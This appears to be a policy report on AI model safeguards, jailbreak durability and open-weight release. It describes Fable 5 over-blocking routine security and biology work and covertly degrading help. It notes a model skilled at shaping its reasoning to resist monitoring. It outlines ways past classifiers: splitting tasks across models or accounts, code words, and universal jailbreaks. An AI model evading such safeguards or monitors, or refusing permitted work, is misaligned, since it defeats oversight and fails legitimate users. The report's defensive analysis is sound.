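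Publishing a model's weights benefits a group only if it would otherwise lack the capability. Commey calculates this gain by multiplying the model's usefulness by the probability that the group still has no substitute after *t* years. That probability is *e*^(−λ*t*), where λ is the rate at which the group gets substitutes. At the baseline rates, and with equal usefulness to each group, release adds about 50% of the model's full value for defenders after one year and about 39% for sophisticated attackers. An opportunist with no other route gains nearly all of it, which is the main reason for caution about publishing.

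Under different assumptions, release can help attackers more than defenders. If defenders get substitutes much faster, release can add 3.7 times as much to attackers as to defenders. Release can also favour attackers who find substitutes quickly, if the model is far more useful for attack than for defence.

Giving selected defenders early access is meant to solve this problem. In Commey's model, it works only if they deploy their protection before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders need two years on average and attackers need three months, a one-year head start succeeds about 11% of the time, and an unlimited one succeeds barely more often. At the baseline rates, where selected defenders take about five months on average to deploy, a four-month head start succeeds about half the time. Such a program may therefore gain more from helping its members install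 fixes than from giving them longer exclusive access.

Commey then compares four policies across 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Open weights with default safeguards are best in 43.6% of them, a defender-first period in 31.3%, permanent closed access in 18.3%, and open weights with minimal restrictions in 6.8%. These percentages are shares of the combinations tried, not probabilities, and they change a lot with the ranges chosen for the assumptions. With wider ranges, closed access is best in 32.3% of cases.

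The baseline assumes that closed access reduces misuse by opportunists to 4% of its level under minimally restricted open weights, and this ratio is not among the thirteen inputs that Commey varies. If safeguards on closed services let through more misuse than that, Commey's model overstates the benefit of closed access. Closed access is the best policy in 38.2% of combinations in the highest quarter of the range for potential misuse by opportunists, and in 2.5% of those in the lowest quarter. So the case for keeping an AI model closed depends most on its safeguards when there are many potential opportunists.

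### Cost, reliability and scale

The shortest route determines when an attack first becomes possible. The damage also depends on how often attacks succeed, what they cost and how many people can carry them out.

Kimi K3 completed AISI's simulated network attack in one of ten attempts, while the most capable closed models completed it in six or seven of ten. Under the simplest version of the formula, Kimi K3 opens the open-weight route for this harm because it can complete the attack. If each attempt has a one-in-ten chance, an attacker who tries ten times has about a 65% chance of at least one success. But the simulation has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. In a real network, a failed first attempt may alert the staff and make the next nine less likely to succeed. One success in ten runs is also weak evidence of the true success rate.

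The result also depends on the harm. On a benchmark that tests whether models can exploit 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running arbitrary code on the target. The most capable models did so in 20 cases on average, according to UK AISI and CAISI. An attacker who needed that ability could not yet have got it from Kimi K3, regardless of the model's average lag.

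Cost can make a later route more dangerous than an earlier one. AISI estimated that a full run on its simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. For $1,000, an attacker gets 11 runs with the Claude models and 840 with V4 Pro. V4 Pro is much worse at this kind of attack, so most of those runs would fail early. They may be useless against a single well-defended company, but the cheap model could do more harm when used against thousands of small, badly maintained networks. If the formula uses an attacker's budget only to exclude unaffordable routes, it leaves out this effect, because a route counts the same whether the attacker can afford one attempt or a thousand.

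*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) shows how cheap preparation has become. Mozilla publishes security fixes for its Firefox browser before users receive them. GLM-5.3 used the published fixes to find the flaws and built attacks on six recent releases for roughly $1,000 each. Loading a web page was enough to let the attacker read files and steal saved passwords. Specialists set up the experiment, so it does not show that a novice could repeat it. But once an attacker has a model this capable, *u* may be days, while defenders still have to wait for the update.

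Routes also differ in how many attacks they can support, since a provider can close a jailbroken account but cannot recall downloaded weights. In the first example, the lag would still be 30 days if the developer fixed the jailbreak on day 40 and attackers then had no access until day 90. The ten days of access may be all that matter for a harm that can happen only once, such as the release of an engineered virus, but the fifty days of restored protection might prevent most of the losses from fraud.

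Attackers can also combine routes, which can make the true lag shorter than any single route in the table. A closed model may explain how a program works but refuse to write code that attacks it. An attacker can give that explanation to a weaker open-weight model, which writes the attack code. Neither model could have done the whole job for that attacker, so testing each model separately would overestimate the lag.

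## How providers' safeguards work

Every safeguard misses some harmful requests and blocks some harmless ones, so providers use several together. Anthropic has published a good deal about how its safeguards work and how often they make mistakes, first for questions about weapons and more recently for hacking.

### One request, layer by layer

Suppose a customer pastes a program into Claude Fable 5 and asks the model to find a security flaw and write code that exploits it. The customer may be a thief or a tester hired by the program's owner.

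Refusal training teaches a model, before customers use it, which requests to answer and which to decline. It works much better on plain requests than on disguised ones. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried thousands of jailbreak attempts about chemical weapons on a Claude model that had only this training, and the model refused 14% of them. False claims of authorisation can also succeed. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the underlying model accepts such claims, when it cannot check them, somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5 does. The Fable model rarely refuses harmless requests on sensitive subjects.

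The next layer is a separate classifier that scores each customer's prompt by how likely it is to be harmful. The service blocks any prompt that scores above a threshold. The classifier can miss a harmful request whose parts are scattered through a long, otherwise innocent prompt. It can also block a harmless prompt that resembles an attack, such as the hired tester's.

A third layer monitors the model's internal activity. As a model reads and writes, it produces large sets of intermediate numbers, called activations. A probe is a simple formula that turns them into a harm score at each token *t*:

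score = σ(*w* · *a* + *b*)

Here *a* is the list of activations at that token, *w* and *b* are numbers learned from labelled examples, and σ converts the result to a value between 0 and 1. A probe needs very little extra computation because the model has already computed the activations. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) calculates that a probe on a mid-sized model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. In the paper's tests, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

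A monitor can also read the reasoning that many models write out before they answer, though that text may be unreliable. Anthropic found that the model behind Fable 5.1 was among the most capable it had tested at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, and took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

Output screening checks an answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway. Customers expect to see words appear at once, so the classifier has to predict from the opening of an answer whether the whole will be harmful. Stopping the answer doesn't remove what the customer has already read. A classifier that checks only the answer may also miss harmful content written in code words that the prompt set up. The software around a classifier can fail too. In one trial by Sharma and colleagues, a fault let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier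 had flagged an answer.

When a classifier flags a request, the provider can refuse it or pass it to a weaker model, as usually happens with Fable 5. In Anthropic's hacking tests, Fable 5.1's classifiers flagged requests so consistently that the model's results were nearly identical to those of Claude Opus 4.8, its fallback model. When the classifiers work, how much help an attacker gets depends on the fallback model.

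Anthropic at first handled requests about building frontier AI models differently. Fable 5 gave these users less effective help without telling them, and the company expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. After an outcry, it apologised and made these safeguards visible, according to Fortune (2026). Willison records that it promised to show customers every switch to the weaker model and to return a reason through the API. Honest customers need this information, but it also shows attackers which prompts have failed.

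The last layer works after the conversation. Automated systems search many stored requests for patterns that no single request would reveal, such as one user trying hundreds of slight variations of a prompt. If they flag something, a small group of approved staff may read it, according to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. The provider can also close the account, but the customer may already have the answer by then.

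### Constitutional classifiers

Anthropic trains its input and output classifiers using a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about what to permit and what to restrict. The rules for chemical weapons permit explaining high-school chemistry but restrict help with purifying certain chemicals.

Anthropic uses other models to turn the rules into training data for its classifiers. A model without safety training writes requests that cover each rule, then writes harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removes accidental refusals. Software translates and paraphrases the examples and rewrites them in the style of known jailbreaks, and a separate model invents new attacks. The researchers add a large pool of harmless requests so that the classifiers learn what to let through. When a new danger appears, staff can change the rules and generate new data.

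The first prototype of the classifiers, designed for robustness over convenience, refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude's website, too high a rate for a commercial product. Sharma and colleagues then added more rules about harmless content, adjusted the thresholds and built the classifiers from a smaller model. The improved version blocked 95% of the jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for refusal training alone. It added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and raised the share of refused conversations by 0.38 percentage points.

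That last figure covers only chemical weapons and represents about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations. With a broader constitution that included biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the same method wrongly refused about 1.74% of traffic. Each new subject that a provider screens for is likely to add more wrongful refusals.

The 2026 successor replaced the separate input and output classifiers with an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the prompt and so has a better chance of recognising code words. This took 50% more compute to run, so Cunningham and colleagues used it only for exchanges that a less compute-intensive classifier had already flagged. Finally, they used a probe as that first classifier.

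The probe's training labels apply to whole answers, but a harmful answer may begin with the same sentences as a harmless one. Ordinary training would therefore push the probe towards a harm score of 50% for the shared opening. The researchers gave most weight to the tokens that the probe scored as most harmful, which let it score the opening as harmless. They also averaged its output over 16 tokens at a time so that one odd word would not stop an answer.

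In the finished system, the probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage. The final decision combines both scores, with a weight of 0.55 on the probe and 0.45 on the classifier. Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs:

| Design | Extra computing, relative to the first design | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% |
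| Cheap classifier, then exchange classifier | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5% | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the finished system needs roughly 1% more compute and wrongly refuses 0.05% of requests, an 87% drop from the 0.38% in 2025. The drop is just under a third when compared with the newer version of the old design in the paper's table, and the finished system refuses slightly more than the two designs before it. The reduction in compute is the larger achievement because it makes screening every request practical. Human testers also found fewer serious failures per attempt.

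### Fable 5's cyber policy and its safety margin

Fable 5's hacking safeguards use the same two-stage design, with training data weighted towards long tasks that an agent does alone. After the model returned to sale in July 2026, Anthropic published a list of what these classifiers should and should not block.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, evading antivirus software | Block |
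| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (breaking into a system to find its weaknesses), writing exploits | Block until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to known good users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Secure coding, installing fixes, analysing logs, responding to break-ins | Allow |

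The categories depend on how useful a technique is to attackers compared with defenders. Anthropic concedes that defenders regularly use some of the prohibited techniques, such as evading antivirus software, but it blocks these techniques because they are common in real attacks and can do great harm.

The boundary also depends on what rival models can do. Finding a flaw counts as low-risk if other widely available models could find it too, and as high-risk otherwise. So as rivals improve, Anthropic can allow more without giving attackers much they couldn't get elsewhere. By September it allowed Fable 5.1 to look for flaws in source code, the text that programmers write. It still blocked searches of compiled programs, because attackers often have no access to the source code.

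These classifiers treat phishing that delivers malicious software as prohibited, but they do not cover fraud and deception without hacking. Separate classifiers block some of that activity, and Anthropic does not consider all of it harmful. A scammer who wants persuasive emails may therefore face different or weaker safeguards than someone who wants ransomware.

Anthropic also blocks some requests that it believes are probably harmless, because its threshold lets through only those that look clearly safe. It calls this band of probably harmless requests a "safety margin". According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A wider margin catches more of the harmful requests that look almost innocent. It also makes small jailbreaks less useful, because a prompt that barely gets past the classifier may only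 get an answer to a harmless request in the margin.

Each adjustment to a safeguard involves a tradeoff. In June, Anthropic trained a new classifier to stop one technique that outside researchers had reported. The classifier blocked the technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding.

A provider can release a model before it has learned to separate dangerous questions from ordinary ones, if it accepts enough false alarms. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, and says that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months. It then rewrote the biology constitution with advice from experts and retrained the classifier. By August, about 85% fewer biology questions went to a weaker model, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Customers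 could now ask about their lab results, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Claude Opus 5.

### Why small error rates block so many harmless requests

Harmful requests are rare, so most of the requests that even an accurate classifier blocks are harmless. Suppose a service receives 10 million requests, of which 100 are harmful, and its classifier blocks 99% of the harmful requests and 1% of the harmless ones. It would block 99 harmful requests and about 100,000 harmless ones.

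The share of flagged requests that are harmful is

*d* × *b* / (*d* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*))

where *d* is the detection rate, *f* is the false-alarm rate and *b* is the share of all requests that are harmful. In this example the result is about one in a thousand. A provider that closed an account at every flag would lose a thousand honest customers for each attacker it removed. If staff checked the flagged requests by hand, at three minutes each, they would need about 5,000 hours.

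Cunningham and colleagues measured a refusal rate of 0.05%. If the false-alarm rate were that low, the number of harmless requests blocked would fall to 5,000, but still only about one flagged request in fifty would be harmful. For half of the flagged requests to be harmful, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one harmless request in 100,000.

The false alarms also fall on a minority of customers. If 1% of the 10 million requests concern computer security and all 5,000 false alarms are among them, the service wrongly blocks about 5% of security requests. At an overall false-alarm rate of 1%, it would block practically all of them.

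Early on, just under 5% of Fable 5 sessions fell back, so the false-alarm rate could be far higher than 0.05%. The two figures are not directly comparable, because a session may contain many requests and Fable 5's classifiers deliberately cover more subjects. But if harmful sessions are rare, almost all the sessions that fell back must have been harmless or at least ambiguous.

### When layers fail together

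Suppose two layers each miss 10% of harmful requests, and the service blocks anything that either layer flags. The chance that a harmful request gets through is 10% multiplied by the chance that the second layer misses a harmful request the first has missed.

Suppose each of two layers misses 10% of harmful requests. If their errors are independent, 1% of harmful requests get past both. If the second layer misses half of what got past the first, 5% get through. If both layers miss exactly the same requests, 10% get through and the second layer adds no protection.

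The layers are unlikely to be fully independent. Classifiers that learn from the same examples tend to have the same blind spots, and attackers search for a prompt that gets past every layer at once. Sharma and colleagues give some idea of what each layer adds, using a sample of prompts from human testers. A model with no safety training gave harmful answers to about 16% of them, a low figure because many testers had reworded their questions until little harmful remained. Refusal training cut this to 14%, adding an input classifier cut it to 2%, and adding an output classifier cut it to 0.5%. Refusal training therefore prevented only about an eighth of the harmful answers, while the output classifier stopped about three-quarters of those that got past the input classifier.

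Layers that work in different ways are more likely to make different mistakes. When Cunningham and colleagues compared scores on jailbreak attempts, the probe's scores matched those of a separate classifier less closely than the scores of two separate classifiers matched each other. Combining the probe with one classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers, although all three were trained on much the same data. These results are a good reason to use a probe, but they don't show that its errors are independent of a classifier's.

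Extra layers also add false alarms. If each of two layers wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests and either can block a request, the service may block up to 2% of them, or 200,000 of the 10 million in the earlier example.

The two-stage design avoids this by blocking only what the first stage escalates and the second stage confirms. However, a request the first stage misses never reaches the second. If each stage independently missed 10% of harmful requests, the two together would miss 19%, compared with 1% if either stage could block a request alone. The first stage therefore has to flag very generously. In the version that used a low-compute classifier for this stage, Cunningham and colleagues set it to catch the vast majority of known attacks.

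### Requests whose harm depends on who asks

A hired security tester and a thief may send identical requests. A classifier that reads only the requests has to treat them alike, however accurate it becomes. Anthropic says the difference is "who is doing the work, and under what authorization". The provider can block both, allow both, or use account checks to learn more about the customer.

Biology has the same problem. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against. The blood-pressure drug captopril came from research in which scientists isolated components of snake venom that make human blood pressure collapse.

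Governments faced this difficulty before AI. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement between countries on export controls, extended its controls to software for breaking into computers. The rule hindered researchers who share newly found flaws across borders. After researchers and major software companies protested, the United States declined to implement the rule as written, and the countries narrowed it (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026, *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*).

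Defenders complained about Fable 5 almost immediately. Rob T. Lee, head of research at the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, told CSO that Fable 5 had passed his routine work to Opus 4.8, including incident response, detection and basic forensics. Anthropic's policy later listed incident response and log analysis as benign, so at least some of these handoffs were mistakes by the company's own standard. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Joseph Perla, whose company routes customers' requests to different models, said his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of such interventions.

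Anthropic said it had been cautious on purpose. When it launched Fable 5, it acknowledged that the safeguards were stricter than ideal and would frustrate some users, and said it aimed to reduce false alarms later. With Fable 5.1, released in September, some users could expect roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. Its safeguards blocked much less defensive coding than Fable 5's, but still more than Opus 5's.

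These improvements address Lee's complaint better than a penetration tester's, because Anthropic intends to block penetration testing for ordinary customers and a more precise classifier would still block it. For security work that is unavailable with Fable 5.1, the company recommends using Opus 5 through a program that verifies customers. Testers who haven't joined such a program may have to use a weaker closed model or an open-weight one, as Hugging Face's staff did after the July break-in.

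### Harm spread over many requests

A harmful project can consist of many small tasks, most of which honest people also ask for. A classifier that judges each request separately may label every one correctly and still miss the project. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi et al., 2025) argues that detecting this kind of misuse requires the provider to keep a record of each user's past requests. The provider then blocks the user when the accumulated evidence points to misuse. A longer record gives the provider more evidence, but an attacker can divide the work among several accounts.

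Keeping records of past use also conflicts with privacy. Many banks, hospitals and law firms want a provider to delete their data at once. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it required even these customers to let it keep their prompts and answers for 30 days. After they objected, it announced a system in September that stores the records in the customer's own cloud account. Software still looks for patterns across sessions and accounts, but according to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, it sends its warnings to the customer, and no Anthropic employee has to review them. A month earlier, OpenAI had announced a system for monitoring without keeping customers' prompts and answers, according to *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026).

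Sending warnings to the customer should work well when a thief has stolen an employee's login, because the company wants to catch the thief. It works less well if the people who receive the warnings are the ones misusing the model. There may also be a temporary gap, because Anthropic planned to introduce its system in phases from the autumn and let eligible customers use Fable 5 and 5.1 with no data retention until it was ready. During that period Anthropic could presumably still screen each of these customers' requests, but it would have had no stored records to search for patterns.

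## How long safeguards hold under attack

By December 2025, British government testers had got past the safeguards of every AI system they had tested, and the better-defended ones took hours. Open-weight models take months to match a closed one. On those figures alone, safeguards fail well before open weights arrive, as the argument's third premise requires. But the time an expert needs is a poor guide to when an ordinary criminal will get past the safeguards, and providers can fix the weaknesses experts find.

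### Hours of expert work

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, describes tests in which the institute's staff posed as attackers and tried to get answers that broke each company's own policies. They found a universal jailbreak for every system they tested. The jailbroken models answered almost as accurately as similar models with no safeguards.

The best safeguards had become much harder to break, however. An expert needed 10 minutes to break one leading system, because a publicly known weakness still worked on it. Another system, released six months later, took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new jailbreak. AISI expected a novice to need far longer. AISI did not name the two systems, so some of the difference may reflect different developers rather than progress over time.

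Both tests concerned biological misuse, which companies defend against more heavily than almost anything else. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that a jailbreak took five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. AISI's testers also found that models answered some harmful requests without any jailbreak. Providers often build a classifier for one subject, and it doesn't block harmful requests about others.

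A model's resistance to attack seems to depend much more on the effort a company puts into its defences than on how capable the model is. AISI compared models' scores on a difficult science test with their resistance to attacks from a public competition, and the scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance.

AISI's later results mostly concern hacking and are not encouraging for providers. In February 2026, AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. That spring, its testers developed a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours, according to The Decoder. The jailbreak worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied for the test, including long exchanges where the model acted as an agent, as Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* also reports. OpenAI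 then updated its safeguards several times, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked.

GPT-5.6 followed in the summer with OpenAI's most robust safeguards to date, according to the company's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). AISI found universal hacking jailbreaks in every round of testing before the launch, some of them within hours. These jailbreaks kept working through long tasks such as finding flaws and writing exploits, and they did not appear to lower the model's scores on public hacking tests, according to Penligent's *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*. OpenAI reproduced the attacks AISI reported and took measures against them. If it made these repairs between rounds, they delayed expert testers by as little as a few hours.

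Criminals would probably take longer than AISI's testers. The testers are professionals working with the company's cooperation, so they presumably don't lose their accounts after a hundred suspicious prompts. An attack that took them seven hours might take a fraudster weeks, and most fraudsters would give up. But many people attack a popular model at once, and only one of them has to succeed.

### FAR.AI's comparison of four models

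FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, tested how far an attacker can get with cheap, widely known methods (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, *AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). The team collected 67 jailbreak components, mostly from published papers, code repositories and online forums. Software combined them at random into 1,000 attacks, and an experienced tester assembled 500 more by hand. In July 2026 the team ran all 1,500 against four leading models, using requests about hacking and about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons.

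The team tried each attack on eight requests per subject and dropped it for that subject if it worked on fewer than half. They tried the remaining attacks on 24 new requests, applied the same cutoff, and then tested those that passed on the full set of 72. An attack that worked on at least 54 of the 72 counted as a universal jailbreak.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one by random search |
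|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

For Grok 4.5, about one random combination in 16 was a universal jailbreak in at least one subject. Hacking was the cheapest subject to jailbreak, at $24, according to FAR.AI's launch statement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). The expert's hand-built attacks succeeded far more often than random ones. Against Grok, 77% were universal jailbreaks, and against Gemini, 46% were. They did best in the same subjects where random attacks had succeeded, so the expert was apparently exploiting the same weak points more efficiently.

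Timm and colleagues also found no universal jailbreak for Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, the previous models from the two companies with strong results. The expert found ten universal jailbreaks on biology for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5, but in every other subject the newer Grok model had about as many as the older one, or more.

Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest safeguards to more than a year of work on layered defences, which Anthropic deployed in May 2025 and OpenAI in July 2025. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, had until recently been fairly pessimistic about whether such defences could work.

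The dollar figures assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, so they are useful for comparing models but not for estimating what a real attacker would pay. The $14,000 figure is a statistical lower bound, because a thousand failures in a row are still compatible with a success rate of about three in a thousand. A longer search with no success would have produced a higher figure. Timm and colleagues checked whether answers were specific and relevant, but not whether they were correct or gave an attacker any uplift.

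Fable 5 could also resist attacks on its biology safeguards more easily than a more useful product could, because in July it was still blocking almost all biology questions, including harmless ones.

The most important limitation is that FAR.AI left out attacks that adapt to the target's responses, which are the ones a determined expert would use. The results for GPT-5.5 show how much this matters. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in 1,500 attempts, while AISI's testers developed one in six hours. Good safeguards now seem to stop people who copy methods from the internet and to delay a skilled attacker by perhaps a day or two of work.

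FAR.AI had found much weaker safeguards in May 2026, when it tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro through DeepSeek's own API. The model refused every direct harmful request. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in *Security Stress Test*, then tried three simple attacks, which took about 15, 45 and 150 minutes of effort and succeeded between 98% and 100% of the time in every subject. The quickest was a jailbreak posted on social media for the previous model, DeepSeek-V3.2, which worked unchanged on the new one. The jailbroken model kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding. Refusing every direct request is therefore very weak evidence that a model is safe to sell.

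If all four models in FAR.AI's comparison could assist with a harm, an attacker would get help fastest from Grok or Gemini. The stronger safeguards matter for harms that need a capability the services with weaker safeguards don't yet have.

### Break rates for newer models

The newest independent figures come from the security company Gray Swan. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that a single attempt to get help with a chemical or biological weapon succeeds. An attempt may run over several messages.

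| Model, November 2026 | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

These rates are low, but attackers can try again. If every attempt had an independent 2.9% chance of success, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success after 24 attempts, or after 11 if the chance were 6.2%. Real attempts are not independent, since a method that has failed ten times will probably fail an eleventh, and repeated failures may get the account closed. A single success is also much less useful than a universal jailbreak, because somebody planning a biological attack would need many correct answers.

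Gray Swan also runs public contests, which give some idea of how rare the necessary skill is. In the second half of November 2026, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models and achieved 157,308 breaks, a rate of 2.8%. The rate ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Only 1,179 people, about a quarter of the participants, broke any model, and they averaged 133 breaks each. Some of the others may have barely tried, though all of them had chosen to enter a jailbreaking contest.

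A model that refused every request would get the top score on all of these tests. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index meant to correct for this. The index combines tests of whether models refuse harmful requests, including under common attacks, with tests of whether they still answer harmless ones.

### Time to break, time to repair and time exposed

Break rates and expert hours describe how hard safeguards are to defeat. The protective lag depends on dates, so durability needs different measures:

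- **Time to first serious break** runs from the launch until an attacker has a jailbreak that gives real help with a serious harm.
- **Repair time** runs from that moment until the provider stops the jailbreak from working.
- **Share of time exposed** is the fraction of the time during which an attacker has a working jailbreak.

Over a long period, the last of these is

share of time exposed = repair time / (time between breaks + repair time)

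where the time between breaks runs from one repair to the next break. If safeguards hold for 60 days at a stretch and each repair takes 5 days, attackers have access for 5 days in every 65, or about 8% of the time.

Fast repairs can reduce exposure as much as strong safeguards can. If the provider cut its repair time from five days to one, exposure would fall from 8% to under 2%. To get the same improvement with five-day repairs, it would need safeguards that held for 300 days at a time.

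The repair time includes the days before the provider finds out. Suppose a criminal gang finds a jailbreak after 60 days and uses it undetected for 40 days, and the provider then takes 5 days to fix it. The provider is exposed for 45 of the 105 days, or 43% of the time. If it counted only from the day it learned of the jailbreak, it would record a repair time of 5 days.

The formula also covers only one attacker at a time. If ten gangs looked for jailbreaks independently and each had access 8% of the time, at least one would have access about 55% of the time. The percentage also doesn't show how long each period of access lasts. Safeguards that hold for 12 days and take one day to repair also give about 8%, but an attacker who needs three uninterrupted days with the model would never get that long.

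AISI's estimates in hours and FAR.AI's in dollars are the closest available measures of time to first break, but both measure the effort an attack takes, not how long after launch it succeeds. Converting six hours of expert work into a date would require knowing how many people with that skill are trying and how soon after launch they start. AISI also found its GPT-5.6 jailbreaks before launch, when OpenAI could still act on them.

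Repair times are mostly secret. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write that neither policymakers nor the public can see how quickly companies respond. They call for an independent body to publish how often each model is broken, how seriously, and how long the developer takes to fix it. Without repair times, nobody outside the companies can calculate what share of the time any commercial model is exposed.

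Evidence on how long safeguards hold is scattered. The old jailbreak that worked on DeepSeek-V4-Pro had survived a change of model. With its June 2026 classifier, Anthropic showed that a provider can fix a particular vulnerability if it accepts more false alarms. Fixing the next one in advance is harder. The think tank CNAS (2026) expects jailbreaks to persist because a defence trained on examples only approximates the boundary between harmful and harmless requests, and attackers can search for places where the approximation is wrong. It wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to meet developers every month to track whether attack or defence is ahead.

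Fixing a jailbreak also depends on someone reporting it to the developer. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. For jailbreaks involving weapons, both companies required researchers to join a bounty program and sign a non-disclosure agreement that covered even resolved findings. Anthropic's newer program for reporting Fable 5 jailbreaks that involve hacking has no such agreement, but it doesn't pay researchers.

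Google tells users to report bad answers through its products, and argues that a disclosure program is unsuitable for jailbreaks because fixing them takes long-term work. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI, the developer of Grok, about a universal jailbreak, with screenshots that included partly redacted instructions for a chemical weapon. xAI sent only an automated reply. Both writers have an interest in better treatment for outside testers, but xAI's response is hard to excuse.

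### How severe a jailbreak is

Counting successful jailbreaks gives a rude joke the same weight as a working exploit. Software security addressed a similar problem with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates flaws on a common scale. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* considers what two decades of experience with such scores could teach about grading jailbreaks.

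Anthropic published a draft of such a scale, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity, in the summer of 2026. It covers only hacking and has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. The person grading a jailbreak scores it on four axes and adds up the scores.

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
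|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have | Nothing new | Expert-level results with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many targets or types of attack it works on | A single software flaw | Many different tasks |
| Ease of weaponization | How little effort and skill with AI it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack | The user does most of the work | The model does most of the work |
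| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the jailbreak | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Already public |

The total score sets a jailbreak's minimum level, which graders can raise if, for example, the jailbreak has no quick fix or exposed an unknown critical flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak with zero capability gain is CJS-0 whatever its other scores.

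Anthropic illustrates the importance of capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software. It would have been serious if a jailbroken model had found Log4Shell in December 2021, when no other tool could. The same discovery today would represent no capability gain, because every scanner already detects the flaw.

A jailbreak tends to become less severe as other tools improve. It is most dangerous just after the model launches, when no other tool can match the model. A provider that wants to preserve the lag before open-weight models catch up should therefore worry most about jailbreaks in the first weeks after launch.

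The draft's discoverability score depends on who holds a jailbreak as well as how good it is, so a difficult jailbreak held by a single ransomware gang could score low even while the gang used it every day. The scores also depend on judgment, so far that of the developers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the draft but note that companies have a reason to understate severity, since they like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing. The rule against lowering a level helps only if developers score the jailbreak honestly in the first place.

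None of the large test results can be converted directly to Anthropic's scale. FAR.AI's universal jailbreaks would score high on breadth, and their components were easy to find. But FAR.AI did not measure capability gain, which could make the difference between a rating of critical and one of CJS-0.

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed its own rating system. In *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, Ferreira (2026) compares it to CVSS and lists capability gain, scope and ease of deployment among its criteria. These closely resemble the first three axes of Anthropic's draft. If the large developers adopted one scale, a government could compare one company's "high" with another's, though it would still want an independent check of the grades.

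### Jailbreak claims in launch week

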